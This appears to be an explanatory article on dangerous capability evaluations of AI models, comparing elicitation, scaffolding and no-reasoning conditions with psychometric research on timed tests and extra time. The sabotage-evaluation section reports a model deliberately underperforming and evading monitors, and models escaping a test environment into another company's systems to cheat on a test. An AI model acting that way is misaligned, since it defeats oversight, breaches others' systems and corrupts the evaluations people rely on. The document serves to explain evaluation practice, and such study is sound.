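# Latent and scaffolded capability in dangerous capability evaluations

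## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what are its test conditions?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. Model developers, government institutes and independent specialists run these tests before a model is released. The results inform decisions about who may use the model, how closely its developer must guard it, and occasionally whether training continues.

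CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible route to harm. An impressive score alone doesn't meet that standard. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges needed to do it. The same model may be of little use to a novice but quite useful to a well-equipped laboratory that lacks only what the model provides.

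### What the tests cover

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and the testers measure how much access raises the success rate. The results depend heavily on what the participants have to do. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work itself. In other tests, the model does the task without human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much as it could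 of a simulated laboratory workflow, modifying the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms.

Cybersecurity tests can closely resemble real attacks, because real attacks also happen on computers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes expert-led testing in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to run commands on the underlying machine. It similarly went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

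Developers also test whether a model can do AI research, because this ability might speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems. The model gets data, computing power and up to three submissions to a leaderboard, and it receives its score after each submission.

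Sabotage evaluations test whether a model could damage the work of the people running it or evade their oversight. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks too. Models have already caused harm without a malicious user. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

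### From a score to a safeguard

Testers choose tasks based on a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with a model, by what route and with what resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which refers to combinations of actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks in the model's capability and types of harm. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include a major intrusion into international financial systems, and the company considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations.

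A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Its wording usually comes from a threat model. In biology, OpenAI ties its "High" level to a novice pursuing a known pathogen and its "Critical" level to an expert pursuing a new one. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold is meaningful help in making a known weapon for someone with a basic technical background, and CB-2 is a functional replacement for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

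Campus Technology reports that the browser and operating-system results led OpenAI to conclude that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In response, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, put all its tool-using work under monitoring, and paused internal workloads until they complied.

People reach such a verdict by weighing a portfolio of tests, not directly from a score, and a verdict of "below the threshold" depends heavily on what the model failed to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does not assign CB-2 to the model, partly because it did not improve on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. How informative such a failure is depends on the conditions under which the model was tested.

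### How a model gets from a question to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Computing that function once is called a forward pass. The input runs through the model's layers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one before, and the scores come out at the end. Separate software then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the list, and the process repeats for the next token.

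An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single forward pass, however hard the question is.

A model can partly get around this limit by writing. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a later pass can use a result that an earlier one produced. A reasoning trace is text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Developers now train models directly to do this. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, and says that its models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

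The model only produces tokens, so it needs a scaffold to act. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated turns and instructions. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next command. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or uses up its token budget, which is the number of tokens it may read and write on the task.

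### One task under three conditions

In one harmless puzzle, you start with 7, and four times in a row you triple the number and then subtract 5. The answer is 367.

In the no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) condition, the model must answer without first writing any reasoning. Some models can represent a three-digit number as one token, so they must produce "367" in a single forward pass, either doing all four rounds of arithmetic within their layers or bypassing them with a shortcut. A model's latent capability is what it can do in this condition.

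With written reasoning allowed, the model may write 16, then 43, then 124, then 367. Each round is then a small calculation that starts from a number already on the page. The model still has no calculator, and if it writes 42 instead of 43, nothing outside the model will catch the error.

With tools and many steps, the model can write a short program and run it. Suppose its first attempt stops a round early and prints 124. The model can have the program print every round, see that it ran three rounds instead of four, correct the loop and run it again. The computer does the multiplication, while the model still has to decide what to compute and notice when the output looks wrong. Scaffolded capability is what a model can do with a reasoning trace, tools and a scaffold.

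On a hundred such puzzles, some with many more rounds, a model might get 20 right when it must answer at once, 80 with written reasoning and 99 with tools. These scores are invented, but this situation is common. Only the test condition changed, meaning everything about a test except the model and the task: the reasoning allowed, tools, budget, attempts and feedback. Each of these three conditions is broad, and its details matter too. For example, MLE-Bench Revised allows three scored submissions, and it would be a different test if it allowed only one blind submission.

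### Elicitation, and two meanings of "latent"

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, by prompting, scaffolding or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, build an agent scaffold, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. The Institute cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as five to twenty times the training computation would have.

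An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do under a stated stronger condition. The condition must be stated because one test can have several gaps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first test therefore had a gap of 66 percentage points relative to the scaffold with a single attempt, and 95 relative to the scaffold with several.

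People often call a capability that an evaluation missed "latent", meaning that the model has it but the evaluation did not draw it out. The AI Security Institute writes of unlocking a model's latent abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that weak elicitation would miss latent dangerous capabilities. Researchers who study reasoning instead use "latent" for work that a model does inside the forward pass without writing it down. It is safer to keep "latent" for that second meaning and to call a capability that the evaluation failed to draw out "unelicited".

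A capability can be latent or unelicited without being both. The first test did not elicit GPT-4 Turbo's skill with buffer overflows, but nothing suggests that the model could have produced those exploits in one pass. A model that answers "367" at once has a latent capability that the test has fully elicited. A no-CoT test measures latent capability, so it can leave most of a model's scaffolded capability unelicited. Confusing latent with unelicited capability can lead to the wrong inference that such a test must reveal any capability that other tests missed.

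### What it takes to have a capability

The figures 20, 80 and 99 could be measurements of one capability or of three different ones. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer an account that partly helps to settle this. They say, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

This account first specifies what counts as an instance of the task and what counts as success. Everything else about how the question reaches the model is a background condition, including the prompt, the scaffold and the method for picking tokens. The running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting in the room and the time he gets with each vase are background conditions. A model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained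 as directed at the task.

"Tried" is in quotation marks because the account doesn't require a view on whether models have intentions. An evaluator can check whether a model "tried" by changing the input. If the puzzle starts from 8 instead of 7, the answer should change to 448, but if "subtract" is replaced with "take away", the answer should still be 367. A model that had only memorised "367" would fail the first check, so its correct answer to the original puzzle would not be evidence that it can do the sum.

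A raw score combines how often a model attempts a task with how often its attempts succeed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes external biology tests on several variants of one model, some with full safeguards and one with none. Every variant with full production safeguards refused a set of requests about evading screening. These refusals are weak evidence about ability, because the variants did not try to answer. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, safety training mostly changes how often a model tries, while written reasoning changes the odds that an attempt succeeds.

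The phrase "some set of background conditions" is a problem because, read literally, it lets the most favorable condition decide whether a model has a capability. The model that scores 99 with tools can solve the puzzles, and its score of 20 only reflects less favorable conditions. One reliable success is enough to establish the capability, while failures never quite rule it out. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

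If a computer does the multiplying, it is unclear whether the model itself can do the sums. The check for trying would rule out a prompt that contains the answer, but not the use of a calculator, because the outputs still respond to the right changes. Harding and Sharadin count the scaffold as a background condition, but they call this choice largely conventional and accept that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. They also allow for narrower, "deployment-specific" abilities, where the evaluator holds fixed whatever users of the model could not change. A perfect filter on a model's outputs would remove an ability of this narrower kind and leave the general one intact. Analysing the word "can" won't settle which narrower ability matters, because that depends on who would have the model and what they could do with it.

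Evaluators have to choose between test conditions that let a model perform at its best and conditions that hold it below that level. In its Critical finding for Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Without the tools, the same model might have tested below the Critical threshold. When a model's scores differ by condition, which score should be used to decide on safeguards?

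## How does a time limit change what a test measures?

Psychologists who test people have faced a similar problem for about a century. Most people score lower on a reasoning test when they have less time, so a tester has to decide how much time to allow and what ability the score measures.

### Power tests and speeded tests

A power test gives every test-taker enough time to do their best. A speeded test has a time limit that makes some test-takers perform below their best. A test can be speeded even if everyone finishes, because some people may finish only by hurrying and get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

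Most test designers want to measure what someone has learned or can work out, rather than speed, and they set a time limit because rooms and supervisors cost money. Daniel Jurich, in a history of timed testing in Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), contrasts this with a pure speed test, where the questions are so easy that anyone would eventually get them all right and the score is how many a person finishes.

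*Ability, motivation, and speed* (Thurstone, 1937) defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of completing a task in infinite time. Suppose someone with no time limit works through puzzles graded from 1 to 10, and solves nearly all the puzzles at level 4, half of those at level 7 and hardly any at level 9. Their ability is 7. With only a minute for each puzzle, the level at which they solve half might drop to 5, but their ability by this definition would still be 7. Similarly, on Thurstone's account, motivation changes how fast a person works but not how difficult a problem they can eventually solve.

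As early as 1921, the psychologist Thurstone wrote in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* that tests in which people race the clock for a few minutes are fair to "bright" minds but don't adequately measure a more deliberative, "profound" kind of intelligence.

No tester can offer unlimited time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, suggest that this may not matter much, because a person's performance probably levels off as they slow down. Someone who has done all they can with a puzzle after ten minutes gains nothing from an eleventh. A test is then close enough to a power test if having to finish it in time doesn't noticeably lower anyone's performance. It is unclear whether many real tests meet this condition. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, argues that treating every real test as a hybrid of speed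 and power is more realistic.

### The speed-ability trade-off

The speed-ability trade-off is the curve that shows how one test-taker's measured ability falls as a time limit makes them work faster. Drawing the curve requires a measure of speed, which depends on how much work a question involves as well as how long someone takes to answer it. In van der Linden's example, one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, while another adds the same two numbers plus 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but had more to do, and may well have worked faster.

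Van der Linden therefore splits the time into the amount of work in the question and the speed of the person. Time equals work divided by speed, much as the time of a journey equals distance divided by speed. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. People's times also vary somewhat at random, so the full model is

$$\ln T_{pi} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\xi_i - \tau_p,\ \sigma_i^2)$$

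Here $T_{pi}$ is the time that person $p$ takes on question $i$, $\xi_i$ is the amount of work the question requires, $\tau_p$ is the person's speed, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the size of the random variation. Psychologists call this a lognormal model because the logarithm of the time follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, so the times themselves have a long tail of slow answers. If $\tau_p$ rises by about 0.69, the typical time halves.

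Ability has its own equation. In the two-parameter logistic model, a standard tool for scoring tests, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Tijmstra and Bolsinova add a term for speed:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_i\left[\theta_p^* + h_p(\tau^* - \tau_p) - \beta_i\right]\right)}$$

The difficulty of the question is $\beta_i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes that difficulty. The target speed, $\tau^*$, is the speed at which people are meant to work on the test. One reasonable choice is the speed that gives a person a 90% chance of finishing in time. The person's target ability, $\theta_p^*$, is the ability they show at the target speed. The function $h_p$ gives the ability the person gains by working more slowly than the target speed or loses by working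 faster. At the target speed, this term is zero and the model reduces to the standard one.

A simulation in the same paper uses a test with 40 questions and a limit of 1,200 seconds. At the target speed, a question takes about 28 seconds on average. In the version with a strong trade-off, $h_p$ is 3.3 times the difference in speed, a value that Tijmstra and Bolsinova took from an experiment with simple tasks and strict limits. If someone has an even chance of getting a question right at the target speed, spending 20% longer on it raises their chance to about 65%. But if they spend 20% longer on every question, they will run out of time after about 35 of the 40.

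Target ability differs from Thurstone's ability, which lies at the slow end of the curve, where more time no longer helps. Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue that when a test has an effective time limit, the limit belongs in the definition of what the test measures. On this view, a tester who wants to measure Thurstone's ability but sets a tight limit has built the wrong test, and it mismeasures the ability of people who follow the instructions and hurry.

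To find someone's curve, a tester has to make the same person work at several speeds, because comparing fast people with slow people won't reveal it. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* (Engelhardt and Goldhammer, 2019) explains that speeding up always lowers a person's ability, but that across people, speed and ability can be positively related, negatively related or unrelated. For example, faster people tend to get more right in reading tasks, probably because good readers recognise words automatically, while slower people tend to succeed in problem-solving tasks.

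*Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (2022), a study of response times in observational data, found that time is typically a weak predictor of whether an answer is right. This doesn't rule out a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because the people in such data chose their own pace, and the same people might perform differently under a much tighter limit.

### One curve, three scores

People with identical abilities can get different scores on a speeded test. Tijmstra and Bolsinova imagine three test-takers, A, B and C, who have the same trade-off curve and take a test of 20 equally difficult questions.

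A works out the right pace at the start and finishes all 20. B and C begin at a slower, more comfortable pace, and after nine questions they have used 90% of the time. B then rushes through the remaining 11. C carries on at the same pace, answers one more question and never reaches the last ten.

The example has no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that all three would get 80% of questions right at the comfortable pace, 60% at the target pace and 20% in a rush. These are the scores they could expect:

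| Test-taker | Questions answered | Expected correct answers | Score if unreached questions don't count | Score if unreached questions count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 9.4 | 47% | 47% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40% |

All three have a target ability of 60%, and only A's score matches it. If the tester ignores unreached questions, C scores far higher than the other two because C disregarded the time limit. B scores much lower than C, even though they behaved identically for the first nine questions and B then tried harder to finish. If the tester counts unreached questions as wrong, C scores lowest, because this treats C as having no chance on questions that C might have got right at the proper pace.

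Large surveys face this problem regularly. In the reading test of one German education survey, fifth-graders did not reach 10.5% of the questions. To compare ways of scoring, Tijmstra and Bolsinova simulated 5,000 test-takers, half of whom worked too slowly for the limit. In a case with a strong trade-off and about a tenth of the answers missing, ignoring the unreached questions overestimated the slow group's target ability by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. Counting them as wrong reduced this to 0.07, but individual errors, ignoring direction, shrank only from 0.44 to 0.38. Some people's scores were now too low and others' still too high, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average.

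A tester can't correct for this afterwards without knowing each person's curve, which a single sitting doesn't reveal. The tester can instead change the test by allowing enough time for everyone, setting a separate limit for each question, or announcing that unreached questions count as wrong so that people can plan accordingly. The resulting tests measure somewhat different abilities. With an announced scoring rule, for instance, the score partly reflects how well people plan. Tijmstra and Bolsinova don't recommend one solution for every purpose, because measuring the best a person can do requires a different test from measuring what they can do under realistic time pressure.

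### When curves cross

In the model, the function $h_p$ can differ from person to person, so some people may lose much more ability than others when they hurry. If everyone's curve had the same shape, a tighter limit would lower everyone's ability by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

Suppose that Mia solves 90% of a set of puzzles with two minutes for each, and Noah solves 75%. With 30 seconds for each, Mia solves only 40% and Noah solves 55%. Their ranking reverses somewhere between the two limits. Mia is better at solving these puzzles slowly and Noah is better at solving them fast, so we can't say which of them is better at the puzzles without specifying the speed.

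Van der Linden points out that scores automatically rank people by ability only if everyone works at the same speed. Otherwise the scores also reflect each person's decision about how fast to go. When people's curves cross, even a tester who holds everyone to the same speed can get one ranking at one speed and the opposite ranking at another. Tijmstra and Bolsinova treat such a reversal as a sign that the attribute being measured has changed. Their curves are hypothetical, but Jurich cites work by Mollenkopf in 1950 that showed time limits influencing people's rank order.

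### Raven's matrices with and without a clock

Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, tested how a time limit affects scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each question in this reasoning test shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that logically completes it from eight options. The questions get progressively harder. The test's designers intended people to take it without a time limit, and Gonthier quotes a comparison with the high jump. It would make little sense to time jumpers while requiring them to start at the lowest bar, because the best might run out of time before showing how high they can jump. Many researchers set a limit anyway to save time.

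Gonthier randomly assigned 295 students at a French university to answer 18 of the test's 36 questions with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Gonthier knew from an earlier study that 20 minutes was enough for virtually everyone, while fewer than half would normally finish in 10. Students with a limit saw a warning beforehand and a countdown on the screen. After each question, the clock stopped while students rated their confidence and described how they had reached the answer. Students with no limit did this too.

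| Result | No limit | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Average time used, in minutes | 11.9 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Average score out of 18 | 10.47 | 9.22 | 8.52 |
| Questions not reached | n/a | 0.22% | 2.24% |
| Average confidence | 63% | 56% | 52% |
| Reliability of the score | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Accuracy fell even with the generous 20-minute limit. The 20-minute group scored below the untimed group by $d = 0.35$ and the 10-minute group by $d = 0.59$, where $d$ is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between the two timed groups ($d = 0.21$) was not.

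Very little of this loss came from students running out of time. In the 20-minute group, students did not reach a total of four questions, and one student accounted for three of those. In the 10-minute group, 84 of the 99 students reached every question, and the other 15 did not reach a total of 40 questions. If they had answered all 40 correctly, the group's average would have risen by only 0.4 points, but it was almost 2 points below the untimed average.

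This result undermines a common way to check whether a test is speeded. According to Jurich, many testers have relied on a rule of thumb from the Educational Testing Service, a large American test developer. The rule counts a test as unspeeded if everyone reaches at least three quarters of the questions and at least 80% of people reach them all. Gonthier's 20-minute test easily passes, but the limit lowered scores by more than a point on average. The rule considers only how many questions people reach, so it misses anyone who finishes by rushing or guessing.

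The timed students hurried from the first question, and more than they needed to. Both timed groups spent about 21 seconds on it on average, compared with 30 for the untimed group, and students with 20 minutes finished with about half their time left. Gonthier reasonably suggests that people who have never taken the test save time early because they can't know how long the later questions will take. A countdown may also make people anxious, although the experiment didn't measure anxiety. Telling people that nearly everyone finishes comfortably in 20 minutes might help, but Gonthier hasn't tested this.

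Time pressure may also have changed how the students reasoned. A good but slow method is to work out the missing figure before looking at the options. On a nine-point scale, students' ratings of how much they did this fell from 6.75 without a limit to 6.19 with ten minutes. Testing the options one by one also declined slightly, though not significantly, so they didn't switch to that method instead. Gonthier thinks they guessed more, which fits their lower confidence, but the experiment didn't measure guessing directly. Students in all three groups were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so those under pressure seem to have known they were doing worse.

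Gonthier also found that timed students were less accurate than untimed students who had spent the same time on a question, and concluded that haste alone can't explain the loss. This comparison is suggestive but not randomised. Of the students who stop after 30 seconds, the untimed ones have probably finished thinking, but the timed ones may have wanted 45, so haste could explain at least part of the difference. The drop in average scores is much firmer evidence because it rests on random assignment.

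The reliability figures in the table show how consistently the 18 questions rank people, with 1 being perfect. With a 10-minute limit, the reliability of scores was just below the conventional minimum of 0.70, although the difference between groups could easily be due to chance. The reliability of response times fell more clearly, from 0.85 without a limit to 0.65 with ten minutes, so the strict limit made the test worse at measuring how fast people naturally work.

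The limit also stopped the strongest students from slowing down considerably on the hard questions, as they did without one. Gonthier's model predicts that, without a limit, a student two standard deviations above average in ability would spend 26 seconds longer per question than one two standard deviations below. With a ten-minute limit, the predicted gap is 8 seconds. *Responses to Raven matrices* cites a similar pattern from an untimed study of the full test, in which a question's average time correlated 0.93 with its difficulty. Surprisingly, Gonthier's stronger students didn't lose detectably more points under the limit than the others.

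An untimed score isn't necessarily someone's best either. Gonthier's untimed students averaged 73 seconds on the second-to-last question and only 45 on the last, probably because some had given up. Most participants were young women at a single university, and other groups might respond differently to a time limit. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a time limit is harmless just because nearly everyone finishes.

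### Does a time limit add a second ability to the score?

A time limit could lower scores without changing what the test measures. Researchers have separately studied whether timed scores also reflect a different ability, mental speed. They mainly use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying factors that could explain why people who do well on some measures also do well on others.

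Jurich describes a 1945 study in which Davidson and Carroll gave people several tests and recorded their timed scores, their untimed scores and how long they took to finish. The untimed scores depended on a factor they called power, and the finishing times depended on speed. These two factors were unrelated, and the timed scores depended on both. Two people could therefore get the same timed score, one by reasoning well and the other by working quickly.

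More recent evidence mostly agrees. Gonthier's review reports that speeded intelligence tests tend to produce a speed factor, and that timed reasoning tests correlate better with other timed tests than with untimed ones. It also cites Tatel and colleagues' meta-analysis of Raven's matrices, which found that a time limit substantially changed how reasoning scores correlated with other abilities. If a time limit only made the test harder for everyone, these correlations should have stayed roughly the same.

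In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) tried to separate the speed factor from reasoning within a single timed test. They gave 200 people Cattell's Culture Fair Test, which has four sets of figure puzzles, each with a limit of three or four minutes. The participants also did a simple reaction task, pressing a key as soon as a plus sign appeared in a rectangle on a screen. They took 263 milliseconds on average when there was one rectangle and 402 when there were four.

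Borter and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of reasoning and the time limit. They assumed that reasoning affects every puzzle equally, while the time limit affects only the late puzzles that at least one person failed to reach, and does so increasingly towards the end. Before this separation, reasoning and reaction time correlated at −0.42, meaning that better reasoners tended to react faster. Afterwards the correlation was −0.32. Borter and colleagues regard this as a slight change, so the well-known link between mental speed and reasoning isn't just a product of timed tests.

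The difference was clearer when they also split the reaction times into two parts. Basic quickness, which was the same however many rectangles there were, correlated with the time-limit factor (−0.29) but hardly at all with reasoning (−0.07). The extra time people needed as the number of choices grew correlated with reasoning (−0.48) but not with the time-limit factor (−0.02). On this evidence, a time limit mixes into a reasoning score some basic quickness that has little to do with reasoning.

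The method looks for the effect of the time limit only in late questions, but Gonthier found that people speed up and lose accuracy from the first question on. Some of the effect has therefore probably stayed in the reasoning factor, which was meant to be free of it. The researchers acknowledge that the time-limit factor may also include other things that change during a test, such as fatigue or learning. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. One study of 367 people found that timed reasoning tests were more closely related to mental speed than untimed ones, while another found no significant difference.

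Some theorists would welcome a speed factor. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* notes that all broad models of intelligence include factors for mental speed. If speed is part of intelligence, a time limit adds something that an intelligence test should measure anyway. In everyday language, "quick" can also mean clever, and some parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales award bonus points for fast answers.

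Gonthier gives several reasons to doubt this argument. There are many kinds of mental speed, and it isn't clear which ones a time limit adds to what the test measures. How fast someone works also depends on their motivation, personality and caution, and they may answer slowly because they are checking their work. In Gonthier's untimed group, students with higher scores took longer on average, with a correlation of 0.51, so people who work fast on difficult reasoning problems don't necessarily do well on them. The dispute is partly about whether "intelligence" should include speed, but even those who include it would have to accept that timed and untimed scores reflect speed to different degrees.

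### What a high correlation settles

The main defence of time limits is that timed and untimed scores usually correlate very well. Jurich describes a 1923 study by Ruch and Koerth, who gave an American army intelligence test to 122 people. The participants wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again, then in red for as long as they liked. Their standard-time scores correlated 0.966 with their double-time scores and 0.945 with their untimed scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other exactly. For a time, many psychologists thought speed and ability were practically interchangeable.

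Davidson and Carroll objected that this method inflates the correlation. Every black answer that a person leaves unchanged counts in both the timed and untimed scores, so the researchers were largely correlating a score with itself. The inflation grows as people finish more questions in the standard time. A fairer comparison would give people two different versions of the test, one timed and one not. Still, Gonthier's review, which also draws on other methods, finds that timed and untimed scores correlate well and that a limit usually has little effect on how people rank.

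This is a good defence if the aim is to rank people. A researcher who needs a rough measure of reasoning for a larger study can probably use a timed version of Raven's matrices. Gonthier accepts this for groups of moderate ability if the limit isn't too severe, but advises against using a timed version to test gifted people or measure anyone's maximum performance.

The correlation between timed and untimed scores does not measure how far a time limit lowers them. If a limit lowers every score by exactly five points, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every timed score is five points too low as a measure of what the person can do without a limit. The correlation is also perfect if the limit halves every score. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a timed test can show whether someone can reach a fixed standard. If a pass in Gonthier's experiment had required 10 correct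 answers, the average untimed student would have passed with 10.47, and the average student with 20 minutes would have failed with 9.22. The limit could produce that result without changing anyone's rank.

A tester who knows the size of the drop can partly correct for it. If a comparable group has taken the test with and without the time limit, the tester can use their results to predict an untimed score from a timed one. The predictions will be rough, because even with a correlation of 0.945, the typical error is about a third of a standard deviation, and the true correlation is likely to be lower for the reason that Davidson and Carroll gave. The correction also assumes that the time limit lowers the new person's score about as much as it lowered the comparison group's. This assumption is least safe for someone unusual, such as a slow worker who can solve problems that nobody else in the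 group could. The same caution applies to scores from people who had extended time or were allowed aids such as a calculator.

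## What do extra time, repeated attempts and permitted aids do to human scores?

Examiners often relax test conditions for some test takers, a change educators call an accommodation. In England, disabled students most often get 25% more time in school examinations, while 50% is more common in the United States. Students usually score higher with accommodations, but the higher score could be a truer measure of their ability or the result of an easier test.

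### What a gain from extra time shows

A mathematics test in small print also tests eyesight, and a tight time limit may also test how fast a student with a learning disability can read. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a 2003 review by Sireci, Li and Scarpati for the US National Research Council, describes the usual way to check for this. Under the "interaction hypothesis", an accommodation should raise the scores of students who need it and leave other students' scores unchanged. This assumes that students without a disability can already do their best within the time limit. If extra time raises their scores too, the limit was holding them back as well, and the test was speeded for everyone.

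Suppose disabled students average 50 marks under the standard time limit and 65 with extra time. If other students average 70 either way, the limit held back only the disabled students. But if the others would rise from 70 to 80 with extra time, giving it only to disabled students narrows the gap from 20 marks to 5. The gap would be 15 if everyone had enough time.

Students without disabilities often gain from extra time too. Sireci and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson in which extra time raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.37 standard deviations and those of other students by 0.30. Chiu and Pearson urged caution about these averages because the studies differed widely in how they gave extra time and to whom. Sireci and colleagues propose a looser hypothesis that allows both groups to gain, as long as students who need the accommodation gain more.

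The strict hypothesis is also hard to test. In 1991, Runyan gave a reading test to 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without, and recorded their scores after 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with disabilities improved significantly. But as Zuriff later objected, anyone who finished within 20 minutes had no chance to improve. The students also didn't know that they would get more time, so they may have hurried from the start. In Gonthier's experiment, hurrying lowered scores even when people finished.

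Camara and colleagues report much larger numbers. They compared students who took the SAT, an American college admission test, in two successive school years. Each part of the test is scored from 200 to 800.

| Students | First sitting | Second sitting | Change in maths | Change in verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without disabilities | Standard time | Standard time | +11.8 | +12.9 |
| With learning disabilities | Standard time | Extra time | +38.1 | +44.6 |
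| With learning disabilities | Extra time | Standard time | −6.1 | −8.6 |

The first row shows the combined effect of a repeated attempt without extra time and several months of schooling. Subtracting it from the second row gives an estimate of the effect of extra time, about 26 points in maths and 32 in verbal. The estimates from the third row are lower, about 18 and 22, if these students would otherwise have gained as much as those in the first row. Some students may have requested extra time after an unusually bad first result, which would inflate the higher estimates.

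Bridgeman and colleagues estimated that students without disabilities would gain about 20 points in maths and 10 in verbal from 50% more time. Extra time therefore seems to raise maths scores by about the same amount in both groups, but to raise verbal scores at least twice as much for students with learning disabilities. This is a rough comparison between separate studies, but the verbal difference makes sense if many of these students read slowly.

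*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review of 37 studies for Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, found similarly mixed results. Most of the studies reported some benefit, and disabled students often gained more than others. In a few studies nobody gained, probably because most students had finished within the standard time. In others, students without disabilities gained more. Lewandowski and colleagues got this result with limits so strict that students were still short of time even with the extra time. Students who don't know the material can't gain much, because extra time only helps with speed.

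Two recent analyses of the same American mathematics test seem to disagree about extra time. Both use computer records of how long each eighth-grader worked on the 2017 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). *Universal by Design* (Ogut, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared students with disabilities who were eligible for extra time. After adjustment for their backgrounds, those who used it were about 4 percentage points more likely to get a question right than those who didn't. *Causal Mediation and Functional Outcome Analysis with Process Data* (Suk and Park, 2026) estimated the effect of being given extra time, whether or not students used it. It found no significant gain by the end of the test among 4,130 students who had disabilities or were still learning English.

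Only about 30% of the students given extra time in Suk and Park's sample used it, so the average would understate any benefit to those who did. In their minute-by-minute scores, students with extra time fell behind early and began to catch up after about 19 minutes, which is consistent with some of them slowing down because they had more time. Students who choose to keep working may be more motivated, which would make Ogut and colleagues' comparison overstate the benefit of extra time.

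Examiners can relax a limit for everyone if it holds everyone back. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, recommend this for written medical examinations, with up to double time. They cite an experiment in which two groups of doctors in training had the same amount of time to diagnose written cases. The group that saw signals suggesting it was behind schedule made 37% more errors. They would keep time limits in practical tests of tasks such as treating a cardiac arrest, where speed is part of the skill.

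### Pace and the gender gap in mathematics

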